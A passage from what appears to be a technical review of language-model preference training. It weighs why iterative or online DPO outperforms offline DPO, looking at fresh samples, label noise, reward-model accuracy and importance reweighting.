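| Iterative DPO, three rounds | Current policy's, best and worst of eight | Reward model | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With noise-free labels, DP3O recovered half of iterative DPO's lead over offline DPO without changing the responses. Measured by the golden model's average reward, it recovered about a third. The rest of the lead could come from fresh samples, the wider gap between the best and worst of eight responses, or both. At 30% noise, iterative DPO lost its advantage over DP3O, and at 45% it did far worse than offline DPO. A reward model trained on nearly random labels misidentifies the best and worst of eight candidates, and each round builds on the previous round's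 mistakes.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai's result seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' shuffling test, in which the preference model's labels on the online responses did little for offline training. The difference may come from how the labels were made. Tang and colleagues used the golden model's preferences directly, so the same pair always got the same label and a second model had no noise to smooth out. The preferences in the Pythia experiment appear to have been drawn at random, so that a response with a 70% chance of winning loses three times in ten. Probabilities help most with random labels like these, which are also closer to human labelling. The small Pythia dataset would also make noisy labels more damaging.

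### Dividing the credit

The data's share of the advantage depends on which part of the data a comparison varies. Estimates differ for the effect of keeping samples current. In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, fresh samples accounted for most or all of GRPO's lead over offline DPO. In the Pythia experiment, they explain at most half of iterative DPO's gain in win rate and at most two-thirds of its gain in average reward, because DP3O recovered the rest without any new responses. The wider gap between the best and worst of eight responses may account for some of what remains. Tang and colleagues' shuffling test suggests a large share for small models, since changing only the order of the pairs removed most of the online advantage on most datasets. None of these experiments isolates the effect of authorship, meaning whether the model's starting checkpoint or other models wrote the responses.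 The closest evidence is Li and Khashabi's near-tie between two kinds of fixed pairs.

These percentages can't be added up, because the contributions they measure depend on each other. A fresh response is useless until it is labelled, so its value depends on how accurate the labeller is on responses unlike those in the original dataset. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, that accuracy declined as the policy moved away from the preference model's training pairs. If a developer improved the reward model before adding fresh samples, each change would account for a different share of the same total gain than if the samples came first.

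Reweighting offline data to imitate fresh samples could provide a further check. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the online lead to a mismatch between the reference model's responses, which offline methods train on, and the trained model's own responses. It reweights fixed pairs to estimate the loss on samples from the current policy. Reweighting can correct how often a response appears in the data, but it can't add a response that nobody sampled. If it recovered the whole online lead, the lead would come from the frequency of responses, and any remaining gap would have to come from new responses.
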